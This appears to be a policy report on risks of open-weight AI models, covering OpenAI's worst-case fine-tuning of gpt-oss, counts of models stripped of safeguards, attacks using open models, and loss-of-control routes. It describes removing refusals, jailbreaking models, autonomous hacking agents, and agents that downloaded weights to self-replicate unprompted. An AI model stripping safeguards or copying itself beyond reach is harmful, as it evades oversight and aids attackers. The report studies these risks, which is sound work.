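People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that the measures against distillation had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one of those people said the new computing rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major models but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A person familiar with its operations estimated that Kimi K4 could be delayed to mid-2027. These are anonymous accounts of internal plans, and Z.AI's delay began before the rule could have had much effect.

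Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that blocking distillation and the chip rule affect developers at different stages. Developers mainly use other models' outputs late in training, to refine performance on particular tasks, so blocking distillation has an earlier effect, on updates to existing models. The long initial training runs need the chips, so the chip rule matters more for the next generation of models.

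Chinese developers have several ways to adapt:

- **Smaller designs.** Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. That is the company's own claim.
- **Domestic chips.** Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs.
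- **Computing elsewhere.** Moonshot, which relies more heavily on overseas data centres, has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe. Much of that computing would need a licence too, if it uses enough advanced American chips.
- **Other sources for distillation.** As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy from, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to a person familiar with its development.

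Distillation could give an American open release an effect beyond its own abilities. The Business Times does not specify which Meta models Moonshot used. If a Chinese developer distils from Muse Spark Open on its own hardware, Meta cannot block it, as Anthropic and OpenAI try to do with distillation from their models. The release could then help speed up the next Chinese model, which the American government is trying to delay.

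Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, though the shift to domestic chips could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions later. A slowdown in Chinese releases would increase the risk added by an American release, because that risk lasts only until someone else publishes an equivalent. On Moonshot's usual schedule, Kimi K4 would have come out around January 2027, and an equally capable American open model published that month would have added little lasting risk. If Kimi K4 arrives in the middle of 2027 and no other Chinese developer publishes an equivalent first, the same American model could be the strongest one available without restrictions for about six months.

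The delay matters only for American models that are more capable than those Chinese companies have already published. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4 will remain available whatever happens to their successors, so an American model that only matches them adds little proliferation risk.

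## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for worst-case misuse

The benchmark scores that CAISI and Epoch AI publish mostly describe models as their developers released them, but anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and may make the model more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous it could become by training it to be as harmful as they could make it, then comparing it with other models and with human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), published alongside the model, reports the results.

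According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of other recent open-weight models, such as Google with Gemma, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are of little use for estimating the harm a copy could do after someone has trained it to stop refusing.

### The threshold and the imagined attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it would give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. Models at that level require safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It could monitor that product but not published weights, so a High rating would have been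 very hard to reconcile with publishing gpt-oss.

OpenAI therefore asked whether someone could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to the fixed threshold of High in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether the model's release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The researchers left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from High there and that a little more training would not change that.

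OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is relevant to a threshold about novices because novices could use whatever it passed on.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. The company then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. It has not released either version.

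### Results in biology

OpenAI compared the biology version with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below High. It used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model. It used jailbreaks to get past the Chinese models' refusals, but did not give those models further training or web access.

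The four main tests covered different parts of the work:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions whose answers people usually learn from experience or from colleagues.
- **Long-form questions:** written answers about each stage of creating a biological threat.
- **ProtocolQA:** finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** finding the mistake in procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not available online.

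Wallace and colleagues presented the scores in charts. The percentages below come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the study, and they fit the paper's description of the results except on one point about o3.

| Test | gpt-oss before the training | gpt-oss after it | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
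| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long-form questions | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The expert scores were not all calculated the same way. On tacit knowledge, the experts' most common answers scored 80%, and a strong individual expert scored 63%. On TroubleshootingBench, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

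The extra training raised gpt-oss's score most on the long-form questions, where the model had scored zero only because it refused to answer. On the two tests of laboratory mistakes, the training added less than three points, and the model stayed well below the experts.

The paper's text and charts are inconsistent about o3. According to the text, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first on that test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also puts o3 ahead, by 1.2 points. The gap is too small to affect the conclusion either way.

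The comparison with the Chinese models matters more for marginal risk. At least one of them came close to gpt-oss or beat it on the first two tests. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss led all three by a statistically significant margin, even before the extra training. Its clearest lead was therefore in solving practical laboratory problems, where models fall furthest short of experts and where better help could matter most to a novice. The lead was only about five to seven points, and OpenAI had not tried to improve the Chinese models in the same way, so the real difference may have been smaller.

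SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it did not test them.

### Results in cybersecurity

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 of them and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. On that test, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

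The second test used five simulated computer networks, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed an attack on any of them without hints. OpenAI expected that a cybersecurity professional could attack all five successfully.

Extra training helped less with hacking than with biology because the original model had not refused the hacking tasks. Web access, which had helped with biology, made little difference to hacking. The model failed mostly for lack of general competence: it misjudged its time, had trouble with its tools, or abandoned promising approaches. Other ways of improving its performance, such as letting it choose between several possible next steps, added at most four points.

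An attacker could also run the model repeatedly on the same problem. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, not with the Chinese models, on the grounds that even the most capable released models were well below High in cybersecurity. That makes sense if the concern is a catastrophic attack, but it leaves the marginal risk of lesser crimes unmeasured. OpenAI therefore did not test whether gpt-oss advanced the abilities of open models in cybersecurity, the field in which CAISI later found it ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528.

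### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the harmful training. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to advance open models' biological abilities significantly, because another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They said their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

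The second conclusion depended on when gpt-oss was released. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the tests. Qwen3 Thinking came out after the week OpenAI had first planned to launch gpt-oss, so gpt-oss would have had fewer strong open rivals if it had launched on time. Postponing the launch for more safety tests therefore reduced the marginal risk of the release as well as the uncertainty about that risk.

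OpenAI judged the model against its own framework, which it wrote before the AI Action Plan came out, so the plan does not appear to have influenced the testing.

OpenAI tested only the larger model, reasonably assuming that the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, was less capable. But this does not fully establish the marginal risk of gpt-oss-20b, because its closest competitors were other models that could run on a laptop, not Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1.

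### What the outside reviewers recommended

Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. Among other changes, it added training on laboratory mistakes, created TroubleshootingBench, and reported refusals separately from cases where the model lacked the ability to answer.

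It gave reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Give the model several tries with a selection step on every test | It had done this on some tests and expected little more from the rest |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test measured something that no other test did, and broader changes to the criteria were outside the scope of the release |
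| Count refusals by closed models as failures, to see what an open model adds | Closed models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would say little about real malicious requests |

The third recommendation was central to the comparison with closed models. If o3 knows an answer but refuses to give it, a slightly weaker model that does answer may be more useful to an attacker. OpenAI's reply was correct about its existing tests, but it also meant that those tests could not measure one of the main ways open weights add risk.

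METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI's model card lists that recommendation as implemented, but METR disagreed because OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would have to exceed, or why. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them.

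OpenAI also kept the review narrow, asking METR for advice on tests that OpenAI could run within 14 business days but not on whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account of the review. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

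### Objections to the study

OpenAI defined High by what novices could do with a model's help, but the study included no novices. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in dangerous work. The tests therefore measure uplift only indirectly, and a model might also help in ways the questions do not cover.

Low scores are more informative than high ones here, because a model that cannot find the mistake in an ordinary procedure is unlikely to guide a novice past such mistakes. But the case for gpt-oss being below High rested heavily on this one skill. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which gave some independent support, but both tests concern the same kind of problem. Zhang quotes the machine-learning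 professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Another objection is that OpenAI evaluated its own model while having a commercial interest in releasing it. It trained gpt-oss, chose most of the tests, set the threshold and made the release decision. Outsiders provided a partial check. SecureBio ran its own tests, and METR published its disagreement about the criteria. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but conference reviewers assess whether the method is sound, not where a company should set its threshold, which is what METR disputed.

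The tests also measured what people could do with gpt-oss in August 2025, whereas the weights will be available indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and a small amount of specialised data, and they accept that better tools or data might have made the model more capable. METR raised a case that OpenAI had excluded, in which a biology startup might invest heavily in retraining the model for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse.

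OpenAI has two answers to this. Its researchers used the company's best training methods, which few attackers could match. And the model failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general competence, which an attacker would find hard to fix without a better model. Also, as newer open models overtake gpt-oss, an attacker with improved tools has less reason to use them on gpt-oss. This limits the risk that gpt-oss adds later, though not the risk from open models as a whole.

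OpenAI accepted the added risk because it was small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can accumulate, and they advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

OpenAI also used filters it had developed for GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological, chemical and nuclear material from gpt-oss's training data, and it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources.

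To see whether the filtering worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data, not of removing the most hazardous texts, and the two models differ in other ways too. Still, it gives little reason to think that the filtering made gpt-oss safer. Wallace and colleagues found this partly reassuring, because if halving the biology data made no difference, an attacker might not gain much by training the model on more of it.

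*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and others, had more encouraging results. The researchers built a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats before training began. Casper and colleagues report in a review of the field that the filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject and took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. They also say that such filtering makes it harder to teach models harmful behaviour with a small amount of further training. O'Brien and Casper each worked on both papers, so the review is not an independent assessment.

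Casper and colleagues attribute the contrast with gpt-oss to differences in how developers filter data. They cannot be more precise because developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed. One plausible reason is that removing half the biology from trillions of words of training data still leaves a great deal of it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject.

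Several limits remain:

- **Lost knowledge.** The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents. A developer that wants its model to help medical researchers has to weigh that loss.
- **Subjects that resist filtering.** Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for broad areas of science but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies, such as toxic language. It is an open question whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.
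- **Scale.** Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and developers do not yet know whether they need stricter filters as models grow.
- **Information from outside.** A filter affects what a model has learned, not what a user gives it or what it finds online. Web access was one of the main reasons why gpt-oss improved on the biology tests.

Developers also have to filter the data before the main training, and they may not discover until the end of an expensive run that the filtering failed. That favours companies that decide early to publish a model. OpenAI announced its open model four months before release, but Meta built Muse Spark Open from a model it had first offered as a closed product. A company that did not filter the data for the closed version cannot simply add the protection when it decides to open the model.

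### Testing of later American releases

It is unclear whether other American developers have tested their open models as thoroughly, and independent evidence is scarce. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, describes itself as the first public study of those models' safety, to its authors' knowledge. Of the three open models, only Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is American. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, did better than all three on the safety benchmarks, but that result does not establish how dangerous an expert team could make Nemotron with further training. The lack of independent studies also does not show that Nvidia never tested this itself.

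Meta has promised that independent directors will approve its safety criteria, but this leaves open whether testers must try to remove a model's safeguards and train it for harmful uses. A useful test of Muse Glimmer would compare it with other models that run on a single graphics card.

The federal government does not ask developers to test open models before release, either in the plan or in the 2026 testing programme, so its policy does not make up for the lack of public evidence.

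Testing matters more for the newer models because they are more capable. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss partly because, even after harmful training, it performed close to or below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. Meta's original Muse Spark scored well above gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The index does not measure biological danger, but a developer of a model like Muse Spark Open would probably find it much harder to show that nobody could push it over the threshold. Zhang reports that in February 2026 even Anthropic, which can monitor its closed models, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

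Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High capability level. Developers would then need new ways to stop people from training the models for harmful tasks, and society would need stronger defences.

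## Evidence on misuse of open-weight models in biology and cyberattack

OpenAI tested gpt-oss to estimate what an attacker might achieve with it. Security firms and academics have recorded what people do with open-weight models, and a laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps novices with practical biology.

Someone who wants to cause serious harm with a downloadable model has to complete four steps.

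| Step | What it takes | What an extra American model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A download and a computer that can run the model, or a service that hosts it | Little, unless the model needs less hardware than its rivals |
| Removal of safeguards | Altering the weights, or finding a copy that someone else has altered | Very little, because unrestricted copies of many models already circulate |
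| Uplift | Help that is better than what the person could get elsewhere | Possibly a lot, if no other available model is as good |
| Practical barriers | Materials, skill, money, a vulnerable target, and avoiding arrest | Nothing directly, though better advice can make up for some missing skill |

An extra American model therefore affects risk mainly through uplift, the help it gives attackers beyond what they already have. The practical barriers are higher in biology than in hacking, because a model can only advise someone who is working with cells and viruses, but it can carry out parts of a cyberattack itself when software connects it to other computers.

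### Unrestricted copies of open models

People who want a model without safeguards rarely have to remove them themselves, because others have already done so and published the results on Hugging Face. Researchers have counted these copies in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025).

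| Study | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Models that someone had deliberately altered to stop refusing, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories (download pages) whose descriptions suggested weakened safeguards, to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |

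None of these totals is exact. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have caught models that people had altered for other reasons. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its results and did not check the sorting by hand.

Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 models altered to remove their safety restrictions. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion, so people with modest computers can run an unrestricted model too.

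Removing safeguards has also become easier. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly altered models a month before a free tool automated the process in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that more than 6,000 models had been altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Of all the repositories it found, 10a Labs traced 57% to Western models, 38% to Chinese models and 1% to models from other countries. It could not identify the origin of the rest. Two American families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, make up 69% of the Western group. That is about 39% of the total, roughly the same share as the Chinese models. France's Mistral makes up another 15% of the Western group.

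The plan can explain very little of the American share, because Meta's Llama models all came out before it and Google's Gemma series was already well established. The other Western families, including gpt-oss, make up about 16% of the Western group, or 9% of the total. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the quarter before the plan, and has since varied between 43% and 51%. The slight fall might be partly due to gpt-oss, but 10a Labs thinks people mostly modify whichever models are already popular.

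Download figures are a poor measure of use, but they give a rough idea of how far the altered models have spread. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the repositories he studied, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. The most popular model on Lin and colleagues' list, with more than 19 million downloads, is an early Mistral model that its developer published without moderation. Many of the people who downloaded it presumably meant no harm.

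10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use unrestricted models. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The others could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. About 30% of the programs use a family of altered models called Dolphin, mainly because it is easy to install. Two of the Dolphin versions that 10a Labs describes are built on Mistral's models, and one GitHub user built two hacking tools with one of them. Ease of use therefore seems to matter more to these programmers than a model's capability or origin.

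In 32 listings on three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found further evidence of criminal interest. Experienced users on these forums taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. A listing or a program shows that someone wanted to cause harm, but neither study could establish the number of victims.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on practical barriers in biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The tasks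 used a harmless virus.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Very few did, in either group.

| Share of participants who completed the core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

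The difference between the two groups amounts to one person, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not show that AI made people worse at the work or that it was useless. The statistical range around the result runs from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6, which would have meant about 17% of the AI group finishing.

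The intermediate results suggest that AI gave some help. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

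Participants with AI became less convinced of its usefulness as the weeks went on, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone do laboratory work may teach a beginner more than reading instructions does. The models also often gave wrong answers in the task that required choosing specific materials, and a novice would have difficulty noticing such mistakes.

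The trial's design could make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. However, an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI, or colleagues. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

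Participants in the trial used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The result is still relevant to gpt-oss because the trial included o3, which OpenAI's harmfully trained version of gpt-oss roughly matched in biology. If o3 and its contemporaries gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss would probably not have given them much more. However, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since better tools built around a model could make it more useful.

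The result is less reassuring about later open models. The trial added OpenAI's GPT-5 for its last few weeks, and by April 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model, open or closed, appears to be public. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model helps, not whether a novice could use its answers.

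Bengio and colleagues report that several developers of closed models added safeguards to their 2025 releases because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An equally capable open-weight model would raise the same concern and have weaker safeguards.

### Attacks that used open models

Records of real attacks are much more plentiful in cybersecurity than in biology. In July 2025, two weeks before the plan came out, Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered a campaign sending malware to government bodies, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The malware, LAMEHUG, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to write commands for gathering information from infected computers. The Ukrainian team attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue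 of attackers' tools and methods, also lists LAMEHUG among the group's tools.

LAMEHUG sent its requests to Qwen through Hugging Face, which hosts many open models online, rather than to a copy the attackers ran themselves. Hugging Face could therefore have blocked the requests if it had recognised them, much as the developer of a closed model could.

Chinese hackers have used open models more extensively. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes the findings of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm that obtained scripts and logs from groups linked to the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to map a company's internet presence. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 says that state-linked groups have more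 than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The groups may also have grown or received new orders, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, explained the hackers' choice of DeepSeek by describing it as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The firm had not recorded any attack with Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. These groups seem to prefer a cheap model that seldom refuses to a more capable one. A very large American model would also be too expensive for them, while a small one would have to compete with DeepSeek on price and how seldom it refuses. The preference also suggests that safeguards on open models deter some experienced attackers, even though they could remove the safeguards.

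One attacker's records give a clearer view of what AI contributed. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), researchers at the American firm Palo Alto Networks found the records because the attacker's AI agent had left a file server exposed. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek, along with four other Chinese model families, and instructed the agent through a messaging app. The agent then searched for targets, chose among them and tried to break in without further help.

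None of the agent's attacks succeeded. In one case it identified 84 servers running a particular program, judged that only one might be vulnerable, and failed to break into it. The attacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three by exploiting a known flaw. Palo Alto Networks estimated that the agent chose targets in minutes, work that would otherwise have taken hundreds of hours.

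### PromptLock

The best-known case involving an American open model is PromptLock, which turned out not to be a crime. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock and described it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reports that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its code as it ran.

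Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack without an operator who knew how to program. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, records that nobody had deployed PromptLock maliciously and that it had caused no actual harm.

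PromptLock is still evidence of what gpt-oss made possible. It ran the model locally, so unlike LAMEHUG, it did not depend on an outside service that could have cut it off. An attacker could have built something similar, and the prototype was discovered only a few weeks after the model's release.

PromptLock may not have needed gpt-oss in particular. LAMEHUG had already used a Qwen model to write commands during an attack, and people could also download that model and run it on their own hardware. gpt-oss-20b may have been better at the work or easier to run, but the prototype did not compare models, so it cannot show how much gpt-oss added.

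### Attacks that used closed models

Criminals and state groups have also caused harm with closed models, despite the developers' monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine describes several abuses of Anthropic's Claude. An extortionist used it to make tactical decisions during attacks and write ransom demands. North Korean operatives used it to invent identities and pass interviews for remote technology jobs that earned money for their government. Another criminal developed several versions of a ransomware program with it and distributed them.

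The Chinese hackers in NDTV's account also used closed American models. A company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT about decrypting messages taken from a computer at a Western think tank. A group that had broken into a Taiwanese technology company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move further into the company's systems.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI to work faster and were deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. Some of that malware sends requests to Google's own closed model, Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) was describing attackers' use of generative AI as "industrial-scale".

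The record therefore contains at least as much serious harm from closed models as from open ones. This does not show that closed models are more dangerous, because their developers can see misuse and report it publicly, whereas most cases involving open models have come to light because investigators examined malware or an attacker made a mistake.

The developer of a closed model can cut off an attacker partway through an attack, which is impossible when the attacker runs a local copy of an open model. Some of the extra harm from open weights may therefore come from longer attacks, and lists of incidents do not capture how long attacks last.

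### Why the lack of a recorded catastrophe is weak evidence

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack or a catastrophic cyberattack that relied on an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues warned in July 2025 that the lack of documented cases should not be taken as evidence of safety.

A short period without a catastrophic attack is weak evidence that open models don't create a risk of one. Suppose they created a 10% chance of such an attack each year. There would still be about an 87% chance of no attack in the 16 months from the release of gpt-oss to December 2026. If open models created no such danger, that chance would be 100%. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance of the dangerous one at about 46% after 16 months without an attack.

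Past misuse is also a poor guide to the risk from newer models. Most of the recorded misuse involves models much less capable than the best open-weight models of late 2026. An attacker might need many months to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so any effect of a 2026 release could take a long time to appear.

Investigators also miss much of what happens. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys and found 175,000 computers around the world running open models that anyone on the internet could reach. Its report, *Silent Brothers*, found that almost half were configured to let the model run code or use other systems. The count leaves out computers that are offline or behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would run a model. Some evidence comes from users' own claims, but these are hard to verify and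 seldom include the model's name. NPR reports, for example, that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bomb attack.

The absence of evidence is more informative about common crimes than about catastrophes. Unrestricted models have been available for more than two years, and security firms routinely examine new malware. If open models had enabled thousands of serious intrusions by people who could not otherwise have carried them out, firms would probably have traced more than a handful. ESET found PromptLock within weeks, before anyone had used it against a victim. But an attacker who uses a local model only to write a fraudulent message or improve some code leaves little evidence, so the record is likely to miss such help.

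Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting before the evidence is in may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Whether any recorded harm depended on an American open model

No recorded cyberattack or biological harm clearly depended on an American open model. In the documented cases where the open model was named, attackers used Chinese models. PromptLock used an American open model but had no victims. The American models that contributed to harm were closed.

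The record is incomplete, so there may be exceptions. TeamT5 could not always identify the models that hackers used. Altered versions of Llama are so common that criminals have almost certainly used some, although they could also have used Qwen or Mistral models. Any harm done with Llama, however, comes from models that Meta released before the plan.

The clearest recorded harm from open-weight models is AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, rather than biological misuse or hacking. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. The harm predates the plan. Kapoor and colleagues described the misuse of open image models in February 2024, and a London company released the best-known of those models, Stable Diffusion, in 2022.

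There is almost no evidence on misuse of the newest American open models, such as Muse Spark Open and Ergo, because they are too recent. If TeamT5 is right that hackers avoid Kimi K3 because of its cost, investigators are more likely to find hackers using a smaller new American model, such as Muse Glimmer, before a larger one.

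## Loss-of-control risk from open-weight models, compared with misuse

Loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm, whereas every recorded attack that used an open-weight model had a person behind it who did. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others consider it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

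According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI system that is capable enough to undermine human control, tends to use its abilities that way, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Publishing a model's weights mainly affects the opportunity, because the developer no longer decides who runs the model, which systems it can reach or whether anyone monitors it.

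Publishing a model's weights could lead to loss of control in three ways. A copy of the model could keep running with nobody able to shut it down. Careless operators could run capable agents without monitoring them. Publication could also help competitors catch up, which would leave the leading developers less time for safety work.

### Copies that nobody can shut down

An agent that uses a closed model would have to steal the weights to run beyond its developer's reach, but one that uses an open-weight model can download them. In experiments for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), some agents told to copy a model to another machine downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

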